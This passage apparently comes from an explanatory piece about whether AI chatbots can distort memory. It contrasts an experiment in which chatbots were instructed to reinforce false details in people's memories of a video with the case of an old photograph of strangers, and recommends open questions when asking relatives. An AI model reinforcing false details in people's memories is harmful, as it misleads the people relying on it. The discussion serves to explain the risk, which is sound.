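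Ordinary chatbots don't have instructions to reinforce false details, and the experiment didn't test labels. It tested people's memories of a video, not their beliefs about a photograph of strangers. The closest parallel is with relatives who remember the person. If the owner of the print asked an elderly aunt, "Did she ever talk about her husband who fell in France?", the aunt might come to remember hearing about him. "What do you remember about her?" would be safer, because any answer about a husband would then have a source other than the model.
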